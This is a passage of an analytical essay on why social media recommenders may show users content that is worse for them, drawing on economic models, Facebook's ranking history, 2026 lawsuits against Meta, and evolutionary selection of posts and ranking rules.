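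In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her effort between a measured task, m, and an unmeasured one, q. Her employer pays her a fixed amount, β, plus a commission, α, on measured output. The cost of her effort, C, depends only on the total. She chooses m and q to maximize:

αm + β − C(m + q)

She has no preference between the tasks themselves, but only the hours she spends on m raise her pay, so with any positive commission she puts all her hours into m. Without a commission, she will still do some work, because people don't mind working up to a point, and will divide it as her employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without q, the best contract of this form pays a fixed wage and no commission, even if the worker doesn't mind a variable income.

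Advertisers pay a platform this kind of commission for each ad shown or clicked. No one pays it according to how users later feel about the time they spent there. The slots in a feed are also limited, like the worker's hours, so giving one to B leaves one fewer for A.

The employer in the model wants both tasks done and loses when q falls, so she has a reason to reduce the commission. An advertiser has no such reason, because it loses little when a user regrets an evening spent on the platform. A subscriber is more like the employer, since her $10 a month works as a fixed wage.

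The model fits better inside the company. A platform that rewards its ranking team for daily opens may lose its users' goodwill, which Holmstrom and Milgrom cite as an asset that firms can't easily measure. They explain pay in fast-food chains the same way. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit, because a bonus would draw their attention away from the restaurant's long-term value. Franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, but they also bear the loss if they damage that value. An engineer with a bonus for daily opens has the franchisee's incentive but doesn't bear the loss if users' goodwill declines.

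Rewarding the measured task does no such damage if work on each task helps with the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a larger commission is better in that case. Learning that a user bakes bread may be an example, since it helps a platform find both what will hold her attention and what she will value. Rewarding engagement draws effort away from welfare only where the platform has to choose between them.

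### Bias toward one seller

A recommender can also send people to particular sellers, who may then change what they offer. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, model a market with two sellers and an intermediary that owns one of them. Some consumers can't see what the sellers offer and rely on the intermediary's advice. Bias is the share of these consumers whom it wrongly sends to its own seller. Each seller chooses u, the value it offers a consumer, and r, what it earns per consumer. Its profit is:

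profit = r × D − C(u, r)

D is the number of customers and C is a fixed cost. Bias raises D for the favored seller. With more customers, that seller gains more from each extra cent of r, so it has a reason to raise r.

If it does this by raising its price, u falls. De Cornière and Taylor call this conflict. It harms consumers because the intermediary sends more of them to the wrong seller, and that seller also offers a worse deal than its rival.

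But u and r can also rise together, which they call congruence. In one of their examples, two websites earn their money from advertising and can charge advertisers more if their content is better. Suppose an improvement costs a site $10,000 and brings in 2 cents more per visitor. The improvement is profitable only if the site has more than 500,000 visitors. A site with 400,000 won't make it, but will if biased recommendations raise its audience to 600,000. Visitors may be better off overall, even though some would have preferred the other site and the other site now has less reason to improve.

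Advertising therefore doesn't by itself put a platform in conflict with its users. If advertisers pay more to appear beside work that people value, a platform can earn more by showing better work. In the two-item example, advertisers pay by the minute and B keeps users longer, so the platform's interests conflict with its users'. Determining which case a real feed resembles requires evidence.

### Steering for revenue rather than attention

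A platform can sometimes earn more by changing how users spend their time on it, even if the total time stays the same. Spotify, for example, offers artists and labels a program called Discovery Mode. According to the terms quoted in Gambato and Sandrini's *Not as Good as It Used to Be* (2024), when an artist or label turns the program on for a song, Spotify charges a commission on streams of that song in the parts of the service where the program is active, but not on its other streams. Gambato and Sandrini call the program the most overt example of a streaming platform's ability to affect what each person listens to.

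Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and plays 1,000 songs (these numbers are invented too). An ordinary song is worth 2 to her and costs the platform 0.4 cents in royalties. A song in the program is worth 1 to her and costs 0.3 cents after the commission. She will renew as long as the average is at least 1.5, so the platform can fill half her listening with songs in the program, saving 50 cents a month. She pays the same fee and listens as much as before, so her engagement figures don't change.

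Gambato and Sandrini study the incentive in a model without commissions. The platform charges listeners a subscription and pays two record labels according to how much of their music it plays. If one label's music is better, that label charges more, so the platform shifts listeners toward the cheaper label. This saves royalties and weakens demand for the better label, which then can't charge as much.

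When the gap in quality between the labels is large, the platform may bias its recommendations until each listener is indifferent between staying and leaving. This is the same participation constraint as before, except that the platform's objective concerns royalties rather than minutes. Listeners who like both labels get the most from the service, so they will put up with the most bias. The better label can also withdraw its music, which the platform needs to survive.

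There is some evidence of similar behavior elsewhere. Gambato and Sandrini cite Freimane, who found that after a regulatory change meant to give publishers more bargaining power, Google News replaced articles from larger publishers with cheaper ones.

Under its terms, Spotify takes a commission on some streams and not on others. The terms don't show how much Discovery Mode changes what people hear, or whether people enjoy it less. Some listeners may even gain from it, because an unknown artist has a good reason to pay for a first hearing if they expect people to keep playing the song afterward.

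A recommender that maximized only listening time would not need data on which songs carry a commission. The evolutionary account, in which feeds evolve to hold attention, therefore gives no reason to expect a program that steers listeners toward those songs. It could be broadened so that ranking rules survive by raising profit, but then the explanation would be profit rather than attention. The principal–agent account predicts the steering more directly, because the company that sets the recommender's objective also collects the commission.

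## Whether platforms misread their users or knowingly work against them

In the examples so far, the platform shows users worse items because it earns more that way. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform designed only to make its users happy, and still find much of the same harm. The platform can measure clicks and time spent but not happiness, so it relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want.

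They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she hopes he'll move it somewhere else. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host isn't selling anything, so changing his financial incentives wouldn't correct his mistake.

### A user in two minds

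Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- Value, v, is what an item is worth to system 2, on average, while system 2 is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants to go on.
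- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- Outside value, W, is what the user would have gained by doing something else in the time one item takes.

At the start of a session, the user is getting something out of the feed. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which give her nothing and cost her W each. If she expects the whole session to leave her worse off, she doesn't open the app at all. So:

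expected utility = max[(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0]

expected session length, if she takes part = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose the home baker watches bread videos with W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9. She wants ten videos on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness, p | Videos she wanted | Extra videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
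| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | – | – | 0 | 0 (she quits) |

As the platform makes its videos more moreish, her sessions double in length, and then she stops coming back. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general result: if the platform can change only p, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero utility. This platform was trying to help her, yet it ends up at the same point as the profit-seeking platform did under the participation constraint.

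The platform can't tell from session length whether a change hurts users, because good changes lengthen sessions too. Suppose it keeps p at 0 and finds a more varied set of bread videos, which raises the span from 0.9 to 13/14. The baker now watches 14 videos, as she did when p was 0.8, but her utility is 14 instead of 6.

Some moreishness can even be good for her if moreish videos are also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. Her utility then peaks at about 14.7, when p is 0.68 and she watches about 12 videos. If the platform keeps raising p until engagement peaks, she watches nearly 30 videos and her utility falls to zero.

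Users with perfect self-control can also lose. Suppose a cookery channel stretches a lesson over more and thinner videos, so span rises to 0.95 and value falls to 1.3. With p still at 0, the baker watches 20 videos instead of 10, and her utility drops from 10 to 6. She chose each video sensibly, given what was on offer. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their model, engagement and utility can diverge only through more moreishness or through longer span at lower value. Where nothing is very moreish and all items are worth about the same, maximizing engagement serves users nearly as well as possible.

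Outsiders who want to help face the same problem. Suppose the baker installs a browser plugin that re-ranks her feed according to her past activity. Its makers may be altruists, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the plugin, without further information, also has to favor whatever engages her most. This part of their argument is the most awkward for the principal–agent account, because if a loyal agent with the same data would build the same feed, the problem is ignorance rather than disloyalty, and changing whom the recommender acts for wouldn't fix it.

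The model assumes that platforms are well-meaning, so it doesn't show that real ones are. Kleinberg and colleagues say that even someone who thinks profit is a large part of the problem needs an account of user psychology. Their model also assumes an unusually shrewd user, who knows what a visit will be worth to her on average and stays away if that value is negative. A real user may keep expecting a quick look and can lose every evening to the platform.

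### What a survey could reveal

If a platform has only misread its users, it can ask them how much time they want to spend and compare that with the time they do spend, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. The baker wanted to watch 10 videos and watched 14. The gap of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8, which the platform could not have learned from session lengths alone. The platform could also check whether people are happier after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

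Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than clicks do, so a platform can't easily use them to rank every post. It also shouldn't simply minimize regret, since a user who never opens the app has no regret about using it. Kleinberg and colleagues would use surveys mainly to decide how far to trust engagement. That is a modest demand, and many platforms already run such surveys.

### How much engagement a better feed costs

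Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar estimate in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* how much engagement a platform would have to give up to serve its users better. In their model, a platform shows two items on each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few people and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across users is zero. If one user in a hundred loves lute music, for example, a lute recording is worth 99 to that user and −1 to each of the others. These values also vary at random from one visit to the next.

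When such enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing everyone the same two popular items forever. Users then pick something on about 84 percent of visits. If the platform found the lute enthusiast and showed her lute music, she would pick something almost every time. Her engagement would rise by less than a fifth, but the value she gets from a visit would rise from about 1.9 to about 99.

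The alternative policy begins by showing each user one popular and one niche item. If her choices lower the probability that she is an enthusiast, the platform goes back to showing two popular items. The results depend on how much weight the platform gives to the next visit compared with the current one.

| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
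| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Trying niche items lowers a platform's engagement by a tenth at first, because most people see one item they like instead of two. A platform that considers only today's engagement counts just that loss, while a patient platform accepts it for a few visits and then benefits for years. So a platform that never tries niche items may be short-sighted rather than greedy.

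These percentages shouldn't be applied to Facebook. Nearly all of the gain in utility goes to the rare enthusiasts, while everyone else does a little worse during the trial period. The model also has no moreish items, so it covers users missing items they would have liked but doesn't cover them spending time they later regret.

Even a tiny loss of engagement can be expensive. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). If revenue moved in step with engagement, a loss of 0.12 percent would cost the company about $240 million a year. An executive could therefore reject a change despite knowing that it would help users and reduce engagement only slightly.

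### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Suppose a platform learns, from evidence other than users' behavior, that its feed is making them worse off. If it had only misread them, we would expect it to change the feed. If its interests conflict with theirs, we would expect it to make only the changes that do little harm to its business. Facebook's history after 2018 comes close to a test of this.

When Mark Zuckerberg announced the "meaningful social interactions" change in January 2018, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. A platform that meant well might have made the same change, and might also have manually favored friends and family in the formula, as Facebook did. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), drawing on leaked company documents in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found that Facebook was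 also motivated by worry that its users were commenting and posting less. The company could have sincerely wanted both to make users' time more valuable and to address the decline in activity.

The formula treated comments and reshares as signs of meaningful exchange, but furious arguments also produce plenty of both. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's data scientists later found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Up to this point, the story fits Kleinberg and colleagues' account well, because the company had mistaken a behavior for a preference and got a feed it hadn't intended.

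Facebook's next steps fit less well with the idea that it misread its users. Its formula boosted posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and the company removed that boost for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo from April 2020 quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg wouldn't extend this change to other posts if it materially reduced the company's count of meaningful interactions. Facebook also weakened its "good for the world" model when people opened the app less often. In both cases it had evidence beyond engagement but limited its response to avoid losing engagement.

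Facebook's weighting of the angry-face reaction looks more like a mistake, or like an organization too nervous to change its main metric, than like a profitable betrayal of its users. *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (Merrill and Oremus 2021, The Washington Post) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted an angry reaction as five likes. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. When the company cut the weight to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall. Facebook had kept a harmful weight for years without gaining anything from it.

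Facebook disputed the broader charge, and a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. The leaked memos are also limited as evidence about user welfare, because a reader may be glad, even on reflection, to have seen a post that is bad for the world. The memos show most clearly that Facebook knew about harm to public debate, which is largely an externality.

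The Reuters report *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, US Court Filings Allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a 2020 Meta research project, drawing on a filing by school districts that are suing the company. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta then ended the research. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. This objection has some basis, because participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But if Meta had mainly wanted to learn what its users wanted, it would have had good reason to run a better study.

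On this evidence, Facebook misread its users in 2018 and knew more by 2020. It made the easy repairs and some that required sacrifice, but held back when its main measures fell too far. Misreading therefore better explains how some of the harm began than why it lasted.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawsuits can force companies to produce internal research, and in 2026 several cases reached trial. In K.G.M. v. Meta, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March, after a five-week trial, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in her harm. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

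Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, without yet setting out its arguments, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. No appeals court ruling had been reported by early November 2026.

A second test trial in Los Angeles, over the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., ended in settlements during jury selection. The teenagers said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both of them. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. after jury selection had begun. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was the last defendant and settled on 2 November, while jury selection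 was still under way, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

### New Mexico and the states' trial

On 24 March, a Santa Fe jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about the risks of sexual exploitation and harm to mental health that its services posed to young users. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, as KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports. In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard three weeks of testimony without a jury on whether Meta's services were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers conduct such as polluting a river. On 6 August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million.

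The ruling comes closer than the Los Angeles verdict to describing a cause. Biedscheid wrote that Meta's platforms are a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). In his description, Meta pursues engagement and harms teenagers as a side effect, which is what the principal–agent account predicts. He also compared Meta to a factory, with harm spreading like pollution to families, schools, hospitals and the police. That comparison fits an externality better than an agency cost, because a factory's neighbors haven't delegated anything to it.

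The March verdict is stronger evidence of what Meta knew. The jury found that the company had misled people about risks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it simply misread its users. Still, a company can mislead the public about a danger without having designed its feed to cause it. Much of the case also concerned adults who prey on children, a danger that depends on messaging and account checks as well as on ranking.

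Meta said it would appeal both decisions. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal of the nuisance ruling to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

New Mexico also won a separate privacy case, which began in 2021 after a British political consulting firm harvested Facebook users' data. In September 2026, a jury found 43 million violations of consumer protection law. It found, among other things, that Meta had made misleading statements about whether it profits from misinformation or hate speech. In October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). Meta plans to appeal that decision too. The case was about what Meta told its users, and the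 penalty doesn't measure harm from its recommender.

The largest trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. It arose from a 2023 federal lawsuit in which 29 states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. The states had investigated Meta after newspaper reports, the first of them in The Wall Street Journal in 2021. The parties settled after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started testifying in Meta's defense but before Zuckerberg had appeared. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), though later reports put the figure at up to $18 billion. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, adds that Meta will withhold $5.3 billion of the settlement unless TikTok and YouTube reach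 similar agreements, and that Florida rejected the deal as too small.

The sum is enormous, but no jury ruled on the central question of whether Meta had set out to addict children. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it doesn't want its chief executive cross-examined while thousands of other cases are pending. Morris, citing a Bloomberg report, puts the number of personal injury cases against the four largest companies at about 9,800.

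### The companies' defense

The companies deny designing their services to addict young people. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." In New Mexico, it argued that the state had ignored the effects of other apps young people use, and that Meta hadn't interfered with any public right such as access to clean air or water (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta also points to more than a decade of work on safety tools.

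The point about complexity is a good argument against blaming a national rise in teenage depression on Instagram. It is weaker against K.G.M., who had to show only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her own case. The safety tools show that Meta recognized some risks and spent money on addressing them. Facebook's record is a reason to ask how much each tool reduced engagement, and whether the company has rejected any because they would have reduced it too much.

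### Whether design can be separated from content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore focused on features such as infinite scroll, which keeps the feed from running out, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap. The defendants objected many times during the trial that the questions were straying into content. An endless feed of dull posts wouldn't keep a child up at night, so the harm seems to depend on the content as well as the feature.

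Kleinberg and colleagues give some theoretical support to this objection by arguing that the effects of interface design depend on the content it presents. Similarly, when a host keeps refilling every bowl, the effect on how much a guest eats is different for chips than for salad.

Break reminders are a good example, since Meta agreed to pauses for children in its settlement with the states. In the model, a break is an item that is worth nothing in itself, doesn't tempt the user to continue, and doesn't satisfy her interest. Mixing breaks into a feed averages their value, span and moreishness with those of the other items. The table below gives one slot in ten to a break, counts breaks toward session length, and otherwise uses the baker's numbers.

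| Feed | Session length without breaks | Session length with breaks | Utility without breaks | Utility with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0) | 10 | 11.1 | 10 | 8.9 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.9) | 19 | 15.4 | 1 | 4.6 |

The same break reminder is a nuisance in one feed and a considerable help in the other, so anyone judging whether such reminders work would have to know what the platform was showing between them.

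A court may be able to judge a feature on its own even if the feature is harmful only because of the content it delivers. A missing handrail is dangerous only because there are stairs, but the builder is still responsible for leaving it out. Similarly, a platform that knows what its feed contains can decide whether to add autoplay.

The recommender is harder to separate from content than autoplay is, because all it does is choose posts. The Los Angeles jury held two companies liable for harm from the design of their services. Biedscheid was more cautious about what he could order Meta to do in future. He ordered limits on teenagers' monthly use and on notifications, among other measures, but cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he couldn't order changes to the algorithm or restrict infinite scroll and autoplay. On his reading, the law would let him find that optimizing for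 engagement was a nuisance but not order Meta to optimize for something else.

### What a finding of negligence shows about cause

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result, even if it didn't intend the harm or know about it. A platform might be negligent because it never asked its users what they thought of their feed when it should have, or because it asked and then ignored the answer. So the negligence finding in K.G.M.'s case doesn't show whether the companies misread her or knowingly worked against her.

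The punitive damages are more informative because California allows them only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the rest of a civil case requires. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A jury that recommends punitive damages has therefore decided that the defendant did not make an innocent mistake, although an appeals court may still disagree.

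In California, a "substantial factor" is one that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm. It has to be more than trivial but needn't be the only cause, so the jury could accept that K.G.M. had other troubles and still find for her. The verdict doesn't show how many other users the same features have harmed, or how badly, and the plaintiffs in the pending cases will have different histories.

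The verdict also doesn't show how much of her harm came from the recommender's objective. Because of Section 230, her lawyers concentrated on features that a chronological feed can also have. An endless chronological feed of friends' posts could also keep a lonely child scrolling. Isolating the effect of the ranking rule would require knowing how she would have fared on the same app, with the same scrolling, but with a different rule for choosing posts. A trial about one person's past can't provide that comparison, but an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds can provide it for a group.

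## Whether posts, ranking systems and companies are literally selected

Every explanation so far has included a decision-maker, either a company that misread its users or one that knew better. The evolutionary account does not need one. If users share furious posts more often than calm ones, furious posts will become more common in feeds, whatever anyone intended. Biologists have worked out what selection requires, so we can check whether posts, ranking rules and companies meet those requirements or "evolve" only in the loose sense that people often say songs do.

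### The conditions for selection

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation), some kinds leave more offspring than others (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so habits that children learn from their parents count as well as genes. He also didn't require resources to be scarce. If one strain of bacteria divides faster than another, its share grows even in a dish with more food than either can use. Selection could therefore act on posts even if users had unlimited attention, as long as they copied some posts faster than others.

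Lewontin's original wording required fitness itself to be heritable, but *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows that only the trait has to be. Suppose tall people have more children than short people, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height then no longer affects how many children people have. Similarly, outraged posts can dominate a feed this week even if users are tired of outrage by next week.

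### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines from the definition of an average:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- The trait is z. Here it is 1 for an outraged post and 0 for a calm one, so its average, z̄, is the outraged share of the feed, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one round of copying.
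- Fitness, w, is the number of copies a post leaves, and w̄ is the average for all posts.
- The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if outraged posts leave more copies than calm ones.
- The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference between a post and its copies, with more weight on posts that leave many copies. It covers every source of change other than selection.

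Suppose a feed holds 20 outraged posts and 80 calm ones (the numbers are invented). Users copy each calm post once and each outraged post three times, and the copies then replace the originals, as today's feed replaces yesterday's. The new feed has 80 calm posts and 60 outraged ones, so the outraged share has risen from 20 percent to 43 percent (60/140).

Suppose 11 percent of the outraged posts' copies lose the trait, perhaps because people soften the wording before passing a post on. Then 6.6 of the 60 copies are calm, and the outraged share reaches only 38 percent.

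Each effect appears in a different term. For a trait that a post either has or lacks, the covariance is the share of posts with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in fitness between the two groups.

| Term | Calculation | Effect on the outraged share, after dividing by the average fitness of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.2 × 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 0.32 | +22.9 points |
| Transmission | 0.2 × 3 × (−0.11) = −0.066 | −4.7 points |

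If every copy keeps the trait, the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change. *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out this special case.

If every round goes the same way, the outraged share passes 70 percent in the third round and then levels off at 83.5 percent, where selection adds as much as faulty copying removes. The population then stops changing even though it still meets Lewontin's three conditions, and he had written that any population meeting them would evolve. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) analyzes balances of this kind. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, in which richer people have more children but children tend to end up poorer than their parents. The conditions are a good guide to when a population will change, but they don't guarantee it.

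The Price equation holds for every population, so no observation can refute it, and some biologists think this makes it useless. Frank cites critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the other side. He accepts that the equation is an identity but defends it as a way to separate selection from other causes. In a feed, a rise in outrage isn't by itself evidence of selection. Suppose users copy all posts equally often, but people who copy calm posts add outrage to two copies in every seven. The outraged share again rises from 20 to 43 percent, but the selection term is zero. Telling the two cases apart requires tracing copies back to their originals.

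### Posts as memes

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for ideas and messages that spread and evolve through communication, much as genes do through reproduction. He presented the comparison as technical, not just metaphorical. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) tested it using Facebook records that showed who had probably copied what from whom. Facebook had no share button for these texts at the time, so people passed them on by copying and pasting them into their own statuses. The researchers traced 4,087 texts that users had posted more than 460 million times in total between April 2009 and October 2011.

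One of the texts began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and included a request for readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. Users posted one version word for word more than 470,000 times, and another, which inserted "thinks that" after the user's name, 60,000 times. They altered about 11 of every 100 copies of this message. The rate varied between texts, and users altered a handful of them in more than half of the copies, mostly because these texts included instructions to add something, such as a place of birth or children's birth weights.

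The 11 percent covers any change to the wording, including changes that preserve the trait. An edit such as "thinks that" leaves the opinion intact, so the example's assumption that 11 percent of copies lose their outrage is probably too high for a message like this one. Other edits changed the subject completely, as in a popular variant in which no one should be without a beer because they couldn't afford one.

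Variation and heredity are therefore easy to find, but differences in fitness are harder to establish because a text can become popular by luck. Adamic and colleagues compared their data with a model in which every copy is equally likely to be copied next. In this model, variants that appear early tend to accumulate more copies. When alterations are very rare, one variant in a hundred ends up with at least 100 copies, even though no variant's wording gives it an advantage. The model fitted most of the texts well, so the researchers concluded that most variants were neutral. The 470,000 copies of the health care message don't show that its wording was better than its rivals'.

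They did find some selection. Variants that included the words "paste if you agree" averaged 2.84 times as many copies as variants of the same text without them. For "see how many people" the ratio was 2.85, close to the factor of three in the worked example. Variants claiming that most readers won't copy the text but that a better sort of person will averaged about 11 copies, compared with about 7 for variants overall. These phrases mainly help a text get copied, as the evolutionary account would predict, and don't make it truer or more useful. But the ratios of nearly three come from a list of the most successful phrases, so they overstate the effect of a typical phrase, and the people who used these phrases may have differed from other users in ways that also affected copying.

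A variant's fitness also depended on its audience. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), people who posted the health care versions averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version complaining about Obamacare averaged +0.96. The message began among liberals, but altered versions spread among people who would not have posted the original.

### Copying or transformation

Many researchers who study culture doubt that selection explains much, because people change what they pass on. Acerbi (2026) argues in *The cultural ecology of social media* that users post to build a reputation, show which side they are on or join in with friends, and that they change content to suit those aims. The "Distracted Boyfriend" photograph spread because people could keep writing new captions for it. Acerbi uses the Facebook study to show how common such changes are, although he gives the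 11 percent as if it were a general rate. He adds that digital copying is free and exact for every post, so fidelity can't explain why some posts spread and others don't.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, puts the objection in terms of the Price equation. He simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones, and measured how unpredictable their songs were. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them accurately, so selection made the songs simpler. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but sometimes forgot a surprising note and replaced it with an obvious one, so the songs became simpler without any selection. In the third, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs still became simpler.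 The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical. A steady trend toward better design is therefore not good evidence of selection in culture, as it is in genetics, where copying is not systematically biased toward any result.

In an experiment called DarwinTunes, short loops of music mutated at random and reproduced according to listeners' preferences. The loops came to sound more like Western pop. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* reports a similar complaint from critics, that real musicians change music deliberately, whereas the experiment left the changes to chance.

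Part of the objection fails because, as Godfrey-Smith argues, selection doesn't need faithful copies. A copy only has to resemble its original more than it resembles a random member of the population. In the worked example, each outraged post leaves three copies and each calm post leaves one, so outrage survives as long as fewer than two-thirds of the outraged posts' copies lose it in each round. The outraged share of the feed levels off at 1 − 1.5m, where m is the proportion of those copies that lose the trait. Even if half of them do, a quarter of the feed stays outraged.

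Share and repost buttons have also made exact copying routine. When a user reposts the baker's photograph, the photograph doesn't change, so the transmission term is zero. Acerbi's point about fidelity therefore supports the evolutionary account more than it weakens it. If all posts are equally easy to copy, people still copy some more than others, and explaining this by users' reputations still explains a difference in fitness.

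The rest of the objection stands. A woman who sees an angry post do well and writes her own hasn't copied it as a repost would, and neither have creators who deliberately adapt to the ranking, but both change the feed. These changes enter through the transmission term, and they can be larger than selection or work against it. In the worked example, making users copy all posts equally often would stop the rise in outrage, but it wouldn't stop a rise caused by people adding outrage to calm posts themselves.

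Fitness is literal for posts that people reshare or paste, since researchers can count the copies. It is only partly literal for styles and subjects that people imitate. A feed contains both, and nobody can tell from the feed alone how much of its outrage came from copying and how much from imitation.

### Ranking rules and A/B tests

Platforms keep or drop ranking rules according to A/B tests, a process that meets Lewontin's conditions fairly well. Engineers propose different versions, which supplies variation. They keep a version that raises the chosen measure and build later ones from it, and they usually discard one that lowers it. Heredity is nearly perfect because each new version is the old code with a few changes.

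A single test is an example of what Godfrey-Smith calls culling, in which some members of a population disappear and none reproduce. He regards culling as part of evolution by natural selection, but not as sufficient for it. But over hundreds of tests, the surviving version acquires a long line of descendants.

Neither Lewontin nor Godfrey-Smith requires variation to be random, so the fact that engineers don't propose changes at random doesn't rule out selection. How random the changes are does affect how much selection explains. If engineers could always predict which change would raise daily opens, the test would only confirm what they had already designed. The more often the results surprise them, the more the test determines what the recommender becomes.

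Tests can also select for things that no one proposed or measured. Suppose engineers submit 100 changes, and 20 of them happen to make the feed harder to put down without making it any better. If 12 of those 20 pass the test, compared with 16 of the other 80, then 43 percent of the changes the platform adopts are of the harmful kind, even if every engineer meant well. The harmful changes pass three times as often as the others, so the arithmetic is the same as for outraged posts.

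Testing versions of a ranking system is close to artificial selection, since employees decide which measure a version has to raise. They can also overrule the test, as Facebook apparently did when it favored friends and family, much as a breeder might keep an animal for its temperament. Ranking rules have fitness in the literal sense, but it depends largely on the test people choose.

### Training that selects for behavior nobody specified

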